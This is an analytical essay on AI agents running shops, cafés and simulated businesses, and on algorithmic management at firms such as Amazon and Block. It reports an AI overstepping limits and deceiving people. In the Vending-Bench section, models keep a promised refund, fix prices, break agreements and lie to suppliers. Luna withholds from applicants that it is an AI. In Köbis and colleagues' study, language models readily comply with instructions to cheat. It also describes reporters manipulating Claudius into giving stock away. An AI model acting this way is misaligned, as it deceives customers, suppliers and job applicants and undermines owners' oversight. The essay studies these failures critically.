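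For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic upgraded the model, added a customer database, inventory tools and payment links, and opened more shops in New York and London. Revenue improved and weeks with a loss largely disappeared, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It is hard to tell why because Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and roles at the same time, as IntuitionLabs points out.

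Claudius remained naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. An employee proposed setting a price for onions to be delivered months later, and Claudius was willing until somebody mentioned that the United States had banned onion futures trading in 1958. It also offered a prospective security officer $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Better accounting software would not have prevented either mistake, because it would not have alerted Claudius to the relevant laws.

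The newsroom kiosk went much worse. Within days, reporters had talked Claudius into cutting every price to zero and buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, which it gave away, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Futurism reports that a second agent was acting as the kiosk's chief executive. Catalini and colleagues would expect this failure if the two agents had the same blind spots, although a human chief executive with no time to read the messages might have done no better.

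### A simulated year of trading

Experiments in a real shop are slow and can't be repeated under the same conditions. Andon Labs therefore also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each model runs the simulation five times, and its score is its average final bank balance.

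Scores rose quickly in 2026. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version of the test where three models ran competing machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The versions differ, so the increase is only a rough measure of progress.

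Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, more than five times Opus 5's balance. Yet *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Petersson doubted "humans can do much better" with the real vending machines. Both could be true if the simulation is much harder than an office snack business, but then success with a real machine would be weak evidence that AI can run more difficult businesses.

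The winning models also cheated. Opus 4.6 promised to refund a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". It agreed with a competitor to fix the price of bottled water. In the July run, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

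The instructions make this behaviour harder to interpret. They tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance after a year, so a model that breaks a promise may be following orders more literally than its operator intended. It may also have recognised that the customers were not real. But a company could easily give a real agent a similar target, and the owner would see a higher balance and might never hear about the refund.

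### Luna's shop

Andon Market is a more serious trial because its agent manages people. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in San Francisco's fashionable Cow Hollow neighborhood. It gave an agent called Luna a corporate card, internet access and security cameras, and told it to open a profitable store. SFist (2026) reported that the founders did not expect a profit. They wanted to see what such an agent could handle and to use the results to improve tests of AI systems, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

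Luna chose the shop's stock of books, candles, prints and games, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised for staff and conducted about 20 interviews, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The calls lasted five to 15 minutes. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, reasoning that saying so would "likely deter good applicants". It hired two full-time workers.

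Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. People at the company handle personnel matters, such as sorting out wages when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg. Software also checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule.

Many of Luna's mistakes were harmless. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter who lived in Afghanistan, and it failed to arrange staff for one of the shop's first days. Other decisions affected the workers more. After the cameras showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna tightened the staff handbook's phone rules. PYMNTS reported that Petersson called this "dystopian".

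Customers pay by picking up a corded telephone and telling Luna what they want to buy. When two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to do this in June, Luna was offline, and the clerk was not allowed to accept any payment. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks before their mugs arrived broken. The shop had come close to the last degree of delegation, in which nothing people can do would change the outcome. However, only a rule prevented the sale, and Andon Labs could have let the clerk use a card reader.

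At other times a clerk has more real authority than the manager. "It's almost like I'm running the store," Felix Carson, one of the clerks, told *IEEE Spectrum* in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Carson sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. This fits Aghion and Tirole's theory well, because Carson can see the floor, while Luna has only photographs of it. Still, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

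The shop's finances are poor. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the shop had taken in about $20,000 after five months, and that running Luna had cost about the same in payments to Anthropic. Luna had estimated that the shop needed around $500 a day to break even, but it was taking in about $130. High prices may be one reason, since Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

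The true loss is probably larger than the $40,000 missing from Luna's budget. Even if all the takings went back into the budget, Luna can have spent only about $60,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the payments to Anthropic ($20,000) would leave $2,500 for stock, the mural, the security system and five months' wages for two people. Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs separately.

### The first dismissal

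In August, Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy soon after the shop opened, then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its policies and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended "parting ways", and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Slashdot, citing SFGATE, reported that the worker had also left during shifts and charged snacks to the shop's credit card.

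Headlines about an AI firing a person therefore overstated Luna's role. On the scale of four degrees, this was at most a decision that an AI makes subject to approval, and a person had to ask the question first. Luna's orders for stock were closer to decisions subject to a veto. Laws in some countries also restrict how far an employer can leave a dismissal to software.

The Next Web reports that Luna had given the worker progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. But etailment, relaying German press reports, says Luna gave no warning for 27 late arrivals at the shop. These accounts may cover different workers or periods, but both describe a very lenient manager. In July, when Luna was running on the newer model Claude Fable 5, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded it as "no issue". Andon Labs then replayed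 the dismissal with seven leading models and published a report titled "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire".

Petersson took this as evidence that AI managers are not more ruthless than human ones, and said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. But he also said that the more ruthless models were more profitable in his company's tests, etailment reports. Luna might be kind to its staff because Andon Labs can afford to lose money. A shop that had to cover its own costs would have a reason to choose a more ruthless model, and Hendrycks's argument about selection depends on choices of this kind.

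Luna was lenient towards the staff but did not reliably follow labour law unless the workers watched out for it, so Andon Labs had to step in several times. In June, Petersson had told *Fortune* that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. That describes how the shop ordered stock much better than how it treated employees.

### A café, and then a company

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, Business Today (2026) reported. An agent called Mona found the coffee beans, set the menu prices, hired staff and applied for food permits. People still make the coffee, according to AP's *The barista is human*. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent most of its budget. A new café has to buy a lot before its first customer arrives, so less than three weeks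 of trading is little evidence of whether this one could eventually make a profit.

Mona's purchases are more informative. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits, and on some days it failed to order any bread, PC Gamer reported. Willison (2026), in *5th May 2026*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed out that there was no stove, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

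The baristas could correct Mona because they knew what was in the kitchen and the mistakes were easy to see. Its habit of messaging them outside working hours was a different kind of problem, since it burdened only the staff. According to Petersson, the café still passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. This is evidence that an AI-run workplace can comply with the law on the day of an inspection, with a company supporting it.

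Skyfall AI wants to buy a business that already works and have an AI run it. Its founders built Maluuba, an AI company that Microsoft bought in 2017. In July 2026 they announced that they would spend up to $1 million on a small online shop or business-software company, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes, and the AI would do the rest. Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue within six months and has promised to publish any failures. The six months could not end before January 2027.

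Revenue is a strange target for such a test. Claudius could have doubled its revenue by selling twice as many metal cubes at a loss. An AI or a person could also double a small software company's sales by spending heavily on advertising. To show what the AI had added, Skyfall would need to report profit and ideally compare its company with similar ones run by people.

### Why a shop is not a market

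All these trials are small, and each shop or café is a single case. They also differ from ordinary businesses in ways that make AI managers look worse. Andon Labs sets out to find failures. Its vending machines stand in offices where many people enjoy tricking an AI, and on most days people try several times to make each deployed agent misbehave. Customers can also negotiate with these agents, which they can't do with an ordinary snack machine.

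Other features make the AI look better. Engineers watch it, correct it and pay the bills when it runs out of money. Some customers come only because an AI is in charge. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name written 13 days after opening, concedes that curiosity will bring people in once but won't sustain a three-year lease. An SFGATE reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September found no other customers.

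The models have also changed quickly. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the first shop, was several generations old by the time Luna dismissed anyone. It failed to see that a discount for nearly every customer was pointless, but that failure is a poor guide to what a current model would do. Newer models still have some weaknesses, as Luna's response to the 91-minute delay shows.

The most important difference is the lack of competitive pressure. No shop in Cow Hollow has to hire an AI because Andon Market did, and Andon Market can lose money for as long as its owner keeps paying. The trials therefore test only the first of the three conditions for competitive delegation, that the AI does the work well enough. The third condition, that somebody else bears the losses from the AI's mistakes, is mostly unmet. Andon Labs pays for most of Luna's mistakes and watches it closely, much like the insurer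 that has to cover every wrong claim.

Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the results. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up. In September 2026 the company announced Pion, a platform on which other people could hand a business over to an agent, with a waiting list for access. Y Combinator, which invested in the start-up, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" in its profile *Andon Labs* and calls the safety of having people in the loop "a mirage". The founders say that such businesses are coming regardless and that they would rather run the first ones while monitoring them. AI developers give the same reason for building advanced AI. The commercial interest doesn't make the published failures less credible, since a company that only wanted to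 sell AI managers would be unlikely to publicize failures such as the eggs.

### A chief executive in a simulated car market

None of these experiments compared the AI's shop with one run by a human on the same budget. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article by Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir, Shaz Ansari and Amal Zahra, compared AI with humans in a business game. The researchers recruited 344 people, including university students and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each player ran a car company in a simulation of the American market, decided matters such as prices and products, and tried to increase the company's value without being dismissed by a virtual board. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game.

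GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including market share and profit. It designed products well and controlled costs. But the virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. GPT-4o had optimised the company for stable conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks, such as the collapse in demand during a pandemic. The best students had avoided long commitments and stayed more flexible. The top executives made much the same mistake as GPT-4o and were also dismissed early.

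So a board that looked only at ordinary years would have preferred the AI and discovered its weakness during a crisis, when competitors using the same model might have discovered it too. That resembles the shared loss in Pinter's economy. However, the result comes from one old model in one game, and a current model might prepare better for shocks. Players also couldn't lose real money or face angry employees. And the virtual board could still dismiss its chief executive, so the game didn't test what happens when a company can no longer replace its AI.

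### Cheating without giving the order

The trials so far test how well an AI manages. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied how people behave when they delegate a task to an AI. Their *Nature* paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, a person rolled a die and was paid more for reporting a higher number, so someone who rolled a two could earn more by claiming a six.

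Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and the experimenters varied how they could instruct the machine.

| How the participant took part | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| By giving rules | Specified what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| By giving examples | Chose the past reports from which the machine would learn | Lower than with rules |
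| By giving a goal | Set the machine somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | 12 to 16% |

Delegation alone accounts for only part of the fall in honesty. Honesty fell by about 20 percentage points when participants delegated using rules, which required anyone who wanted to cheat to write down that a two should become a six. It fell by about another 60 points when they delegated using goals, which let them cheat by moving a setting towards profit, without describing the cheating. The pattern held whether participants had to delegate or could choose to.

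This gives a manager a reason to delegate to an agent besides its speed or skill. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to spend less on wages. She would be ashamed to tell a shift manager to delete twenty minutes from everyone's timesheet, and he could refuse or report her. Instead, she tells an agent to reduce labour costs by 8%. If the agent trims the timesheets, she saves the money and can sincerely say she never ordered it. She may not want to know how it met the target. The instruction in Vending-Bench to do whatever it takes works the same way, except that Andon Labs reads the logs and publishes what it finds.

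Managers have always been able to do this with people. An executive can give a salesman an impossible target and avoid asking how he met it. Köbis and colleagues therefore also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. Participants did not always ask the language models to cheat more than they asked people to. The larger difference was that the language models were far more likely to comply when told to cheat as much as possible, while many of the human agents refused.

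Anthropic's worry about would-be dictators also applies here, on the scale of one restaurant. An owner who replaces her shift manager with an obedient agent no longer has a manager who might refuse an order or witness what she does.

The experiments have limits. The sums were small, and the participants did not know anyone they might harm and faced no inspector or lawsuit. Workers can take a real restaurant owner to court over missing wages, and an agent's logs may be better evidence against her than a conversation in a back office. The models in the study are also older than those that businesses use now. Even so, the experiments isolate the effect of having something to gain from ignoring what an agent does. The shop trials cannot do this, because Andon Labs expected to publish whatever its agents did and so had little to gain from ignoring it.

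Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings would stop the models from cheating. General reminders to be ethical did little. An explicit ban on misreporting in this task worked best, especially when it appeared in the user's instructions, but it usually did not stop all the cheating. In a business, the person who writes those instructions would often profit from leaving the ban out.

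## How much management employers have handed to software

Andon Labs could afford to let an AI hire staff and lose money. Ordinary employers have mostly handed over smaller parts of a manager's job, usually to much simpler software. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, ran the first representative survey of employers' use of such software across several countries. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the responses of mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States.

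The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on a survey that asked whether each firm had software for any of 15 tasks. Some tasks involved instructing workers, such as setting shifts or assigning clients. Others involved monitoring workers' hours, speed, location or tone on the telephone, or evaluating them by setting targets and rewarding or penalising performance.

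| Share of firms with at least one tool | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| To instruct workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| To monitor workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| To evaluate workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |
| For any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools. Among Japanese firms that had any of the tools, most used only one type.

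Firms were more cautious about using software for decisions that could hurt somebody. Across the six countries, 23% had software to reward good performance and 14% had software to penalise poor performance. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that 44% of firms in the EU use software to track working time, but only 6% use it to monitor the content or tone of conversations and emails.

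These figures don't show how often software decides without a person. The OECD counted any tool that "fully or partially" automates a manager's task, including software that collects data about workers without processing it, so an electronic time clock would qualify. The European Parliamentary Research Service distinguishes software that informs a manager, software that proposes a decision for the manager to approve, and software that acts with little or no human involvement. It concludes that many current systems only assist managers or handle predefined situations. Nobody has counted the decisions, however, and the Service bases its conclusion on a review of other research.

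The managers in the OECD survey did not generally feel that software had replaced them. Of those whose firms used it, 60% thought it had improved their decisions, because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide for themselves. So some may have gained authority. But 27% said they or others could not follow the software's logic, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. A manager can still reject a rota when she can't follow the logic behind it, but she will find it hard to tell whether she should.

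### Why surveys disagree so much

The European Parliamentary Research Service compared the results of four 2024 surveys of Europeans on algorithmic management, meaning software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers.

| Survey | Who answered | Share in the EU | Share in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers | 42.3% | 38.1% |
| Eurobarometer | Workers | 51.3% | 47.5% |
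| European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks | Workplaces | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| OECD employer survey | Firms | 79% (four countries) | 78% |

The OECD's figure for German firms is five times the enterprise survey's because the two surveys used different questions and samples. The enterprise survey asked whether "machines, systems or computers" monitored performance, while the OECD asked about a longer list of tasks and accepted partial automation. The OECD also left out the smallest companies, which use less of this software. A study for the European Commission gives another figure, a quarter of workplaces, according to Desmarais (2025).

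Counting companies and counting workers would give different results even if everybody asked the same question. If, for example, one company has 910 employees and nine others have ten each, and only the large one uses software to assign tasks, then 10% of companies use it but it may affect 91% of workers. If all ten companies use it for one employee each, the figures are 100% of companies and 1% of workers.

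Results also differ between the worker surveys. Denmark had the highest share in the European Working Conditions Survey, at 70.1%, but was below the EU average in the Eurobarometer.

Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), the most recent large study, uses the European Working Conditions Survey to look at three functions separately. Among employees in the EU, 19% said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that one allocated their tasks, and 10% that one determined their working hours. Because these groups can overlap, the share subject to at least one of the three is between 19% and 47%. The European Parliamentary Research Service's figure of 42.3% fits that range only if few people were subject to more than one, so it may rest on a wider definition.

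Even Eurofound's figures group very different arrangements together. A program that assigns a nurse shifts she can swap with a colleague counts as determining working hours, and so does one that cuts a shop assistant's hours without explanation. In the OECD's total, a firm with a digital rota would count the same as a firm with an agent that dismisses staff. To measure delegation, a survey would have to ask how often managers disagree with the software and whose decision stands when they do.

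### What the 2026 figures on AI add

Most of this software isn't AI in the current sense, and the 2024 surveys came before most companies had tried AI agents. Newer figures cover agents but provide little information about management. McKinsey, a consultancy, found in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. That figure includes agents that write code or answer customers as well as those that supervise staff.

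Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents reported any effect on operating profit, a share no larger than a year earlier. New systems often take time to pay off, and a firm that saves money may pass the saving on to its customers, as the two delivery companies might have done. But the figures suggest that many firms are expanding their use of agents before they can see a return.

The US Census Bureau asks a broader sample of businesses whether they have used AI recently. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both discussed in August 2026. In autumn 2025, an older version of the question, which mentioned only producing goods and services, had put the share closer to 10%. The new wording therefore raised measured adoption by more than the next eight months of real growth did.

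The OECD found that about nine in ten American firms use algorithmic management, while the Census Bureau found that about two in ten American businesses use AI. The Census sample includes many very small businesses, which explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes from firms that use ordinary software, such as time clocks and scheduling programs that follow fixed rules. Such software can still take authority away from a manager, but it doesn't pursue aims of its own, so Pinter's worry about agents that divert a firm's resources doesn't apply to it.

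### Amazon's warehouses

At Amazon, the dispute is over whether managers may ignore the software. Business Insider obtained internal documents and messages about Full Facility Load Balancing, a system the company has been testing in its warehouses. The system tracks package volumes and forecasts, and about every three minutes it recommends moving staff to the areas that need them, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*. A related program, Doplers, calculates how many staff a site needs.

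The documents projected that the system could save $193 million and nearly seven million working hours a year. That is about $28 per hour saved, so the expected benefit is mainly a smaller wage bill. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

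Many managers ignored the recommendations or found ways around them. They complained that the software removed people after a dip in volume that would last only minutes, took staff from critical areas, and left some workers idle while systems synchronised. One supervisor said that packages had to circle the warehouse several times as a result. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports that another asked whether the software understood that a very large man was better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67. Soon after the pilot began at one site, a manager asked the engineers to turn the system off and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to temporarily stop enforcing its decisions, according to newmoney's *Amazon*.

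Amazon's planners wrote that recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits undermined even the best models. They also argued that nobody could meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions, and they made stricter enforcement the goal for 2026.

An Amazon spokesperson said the premise of Business Insider's article was incorrect, that the company was testing the technology at only a small number of American sites, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. According to the Chinese site ifeng (2026), the spokesperson added that some of the quoted views came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. Amazon says it is still adjusting the system in response to employees' comments, and that the tools are meant to make staffing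 more consistent rather than to replace managers' judgement.

Both accounts could be accurate, since one describes a plan and the other describes present practice. If the planned enforcement takes effect, the software would go from advising managers to making the decisions, and a manager would have at best a veto. The program revises its plan 20 times an hour, so spending one minute checking each revision would take up a third of her shift.

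The planners are partly right about measurement. If managers follow the software only when they already agree with it, Amazon can't learn how the software's decisions would have turned out when they disagree. But the company could enforce the decisions for a few weeks at some randomly chosen sites and compare the results, without permanently removing the override. The overrides also show where managers think the software has missed something.

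Aghion and Tirole's model explains why neither side gives way. Managers have information that the software lacks, such as who is quick on their feet, and overruling them wastes it. But their interests also differ from head office's. According to ifeng, Amazon's own documents describe managers who kept more staff than they needed and hid hours by editing time records. A manager whose area has to meet a target would like spare workers, whereas head office has to pay for them. Software gives head office a way to recover authority that its managers had acquired. That authority would then go to other people at Amazon, who could still switch the system off, as the product manager did.

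### Block's intelligence layer

Block, the American company that owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that AI tools had changed what it takes to run a company, and that a smaller team using them could do more.

A few weeks later, Dorsey and Roelof Botha, a venture capitalist on Block's board, described what was meant to replace the old structure in an essay called *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They argued that companies have layers of managers mainly to carry information up and down. Block's staff work remotely, so their plans, code and decisions leave digital records, which AI could use to keep an up-to-date model of the whole company. A second model would describe customers, based on their payments. A central "intelligence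 layer" would then combine Block's products into offers for particular customers, such as a short-term loan for a restaurant whose takings are about to dip. There would be no permanent middle management, and employees would be specialists, people responsible for a particular problem for a limited time, or "player-coaches" who do the work and develop other staff.

Block did cut staff, and some of its tools exist. Its engineers have used Goose, an AI agent the company built and released publicly in early 2025, for coding and other tasks. The coordinating system is a design, which Block's essay presents as the start of a transition. The essay doesn't count the decisions that software already makes at the company. People would still be responsible for the problems under this design, so it does not describe an AI chief executive. It would move information, and perhaps real authority, from managers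 to a system that a few people at the top control.

Block had also been removing managers for reasons other than AI, and might have continued without it. The company grew from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to about 13,000 in 2023, and Dorsey later acknowledged that it had hired too many people. In March 2025 he dismissed about 930 people, including 80 managers, and moved nearly 200 other managers into non-management jobs. He said then that the aim was not to replace people with AI.

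Many employers seem to be cutting jobs before AI is ready to do them. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026), by Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, reports a survey of about 1,000 executives. About 60% said their organisations had already reduced staff in anticipation of AI, but only 2% said they had made large reductions because of AI they were already using.

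### Are middle managers disappearing?

Some companies now have fewer managers per worker. Gallup, a polling company, found that the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. Middle managers accounted for almost a third of layoffs in 2023, compared with a fifth in 2018, according to the workforce analysts Live Data Technologies. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told his divisions in September 2024 to raise the number of non-managers per manager by at least 15% within about six months.

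Much of this happened before AI agents could have caused it, and companies were removing layers of management long before that. *The Flattening Firm* (Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, 2006) studied more than 300 large American companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. The number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, while the number of levels between division heads and the chief executive fell.

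The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 8 million people in management occupations in May 2019 and about 10.5 million in May 2023. The increase is weak evidence about middle management at large companies, because the agency changed its methods during that time and the category includes everyone from chief executives to fast-food restaurant managers. But it does make a general collapse in management jobs before 2023 very unlikely.

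The best evidence that AI can reduce the need for managers concerns tasks rather than jobs. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) studied software developers who got free access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, because their open-source projects were popular enough. It compared developers just above and below the cut-off to separate the tool's effect from other differences between them. Developers with access shifted towards writing code, and the share of their activity spent on project management fell by about a quarter. If the same happened inside companies, they might need fewer coordinators. But these developers mostly managed their own volunteer projects, and spending less time on coordination doesn't mean that employees could work without a manager.

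Evidence on jobs suggests that AI is displacing junior staff, if anyone, rather than managers. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed about 285,000 American firms. After early 2023, junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment kept growing. Senior staff are not necessarily managers, and a difference between adopters and other firms doesn't prove that AI caused it. Still, if AI were replacing managers on a large scale, senior employment should have fallen, and up to 2025 it hadn't. If the pattern lasts, it would support Catalini and colleagues' fear that firms will stop training the people who could later check the AI.

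### Why employers say they do it

The argument that competition leads to AI rule depends on employers delegating to software because their rivals do, but employers give many other reasons. The Amazon documents emphasise labour costs. Cost can also deter employers, since firms in the OECD survey without such software most often blamed its price. Staff resistance came second in five of the six countries, while American firms more often said they lacked the skills.

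It is harder to judge whether firms buy the software for speed. Managers in the OECD survey said that it helped them decide faster, but they noticed this benefit afterwards, and it may not be why their firms bought the software. Eurofound suggests that regulation may be a motive in finance and transport, two of the sectors that use algorithmic management most, because firms need to show that they comply. A haulage company, for example, might record its drivers' hours to satisfy an inspector rather than to move faster than its competitors.

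Some executives do mention competitors, or at least a fear of them. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% agreed that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. IBM sells AI to chief executives, though, and the question was about technology in general rather than management. Dorsey wrote that he expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year, and that he preferred to act early rather than be forced to. He was responding to competition he expected, and his statement gave other chief executives a reason to expect it too.

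That is very close to fashion. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations copy one another when they are unsure what works, because copying a respected firm looks reasonable whether or not it helps. McKinsey's figures are consistent with this. Many more large firms are scaling agents, but the share of respondents who report any effect on profit has not grown. Investors may also encourage the copying, since Block's share price jumped after Dorsey announced the cuts.

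Employers may also explain job cuts in the way that makes them look better, by saying they are investing in AI rather than that they hired too many people. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded about 1.2 million job cuts announced by American employers in 2025, and employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of them, fewer than one in 20. That number may be too high if employers used AI as an excuse, or too low if they didn't want to admit to replacing people. Jassy told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. In October, after the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, he said the reason was culture and the cuts weren't really driven by AI, at least not yet.

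No data separates these motives for algorithmic management. Asking employers for their reasons more carefully would not be enough, because cost and competition can produce the same answer. In the invented example of the two delivery companies, North delegates because it earns more that way whatever South does. Its manager could truthfully say that she did it to save money, and so could the manager of a monopoly. The motives differ in whether the firm would have kept its managers if its competitors had kept theirs, and none of these surveys included that question.

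Economists have found ways to answer such questions for older technology. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016), Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen studied the removal of quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing, which exposed some European firms to much more competition than others. The more exposed firms adopted more computers and filed more patents, so competition can make firms adopt technology they otherwise wouldn't. But giving an employee a computer doesn't take decisions away from her, so a similar study of AI managers would need records of which decisions each firm had delegated, and when.

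## AI systems with official titles, and laws that require a human decision

Employers that delegate decisions to software rarely give it a title. A few companies and governments have named an AI as chief executive, board member or minister, but there is little sign that these AIs decide anything important.

### Two chief executives

In August 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, made a virtual woman called Tang Yu the "rotating CEO" of its main subsidiary. Tang Yu was to improve the flow, quality and speed of work and to serve as a data hub and analytical tool, according to CXOTV News' *NetDragon Appoints its First Virtual CEO*, which is much the same as what ordinary management software does. Chinese law requires every company to have a legal representative who acts in its name. Software can't fill that post, so a person must still sign for the subsidiary. In April 2024 NetDragon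 (2024) announced that Tang Yu had won an industry prize as China's best virtual employee.

A column in Mint from early 2026 credits Tang Yu with much more. It claims that the company's shares rose by 10% in the six months after the appointment, that operational delays fell by 15%, and that operating expenses fell by 15.6%. The column gives no source for these figures and doesn't separate Tang Yu's effect from anything else that happened. A 10% rise is also unremarkable, because a share whose price typically moves by 40% in a year will typically move by about 28% in six months. The column credits Tang Yu with the good results but blames the market for a 27.9% fall in revenue in the first half of 2025.

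Dictador, a Colombian rum producer, also appointed an AI chief executive in 2022, a robot called Mika built by Hanson Robotics. Mika's work includes looking for potential clients and choosing artists to collaborate on designs. Dictador told *Insider* in 2023 that human executives still made the major decisions, such as hiring and firing. Mint reports that Dictador's revenue has grown more slowly than the industry average, but this is no better evidence against Mika than the share price is for Tang Yu. A company that sells expensive rum can profit from the publicity even if its robot makes no decisions. Both systems still had their titles in early 2026, though neither comes close to the AI chief executive that Altman wants OpenAI to have.

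### Votes and vetoes in the boardroom

International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, added an AI called Aiden Insight to its board in early 2024 as an observer that can supply analysis but has no vote. Law professor Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, mentions IHC as an example of companies experimenting with AI in the boardroom. He adds that no corporation has yet done without managers' discretion, because too many changes are impossible to foresee.

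Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further in October 2025 when it announced that a system called SKAI would join its board as a voting member. SKAI's vote would decide a question only if the board's eight human members split four to four, and the government, which owns the fund, could remove SKAI. The vote's legal force is also doubtful, because Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allowed only humans to sit on boards at the time of the announcement. Boards rarely publish their minutes, so outsiders can't tell whether SKAI has changed any decision.

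An AI can have power over a board without having a vote. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. Legally VITAL was only an observer, but the partners agreed not to make any investment that its analysis didn't support. This gave the program a veto over new investments, although the partners could have dropped the rule at any time.

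### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the Albanian government's website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join his cabinet and make all decisions on public tenders, which he said would become "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, 2025). Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU requires it to make progress against corruption first.

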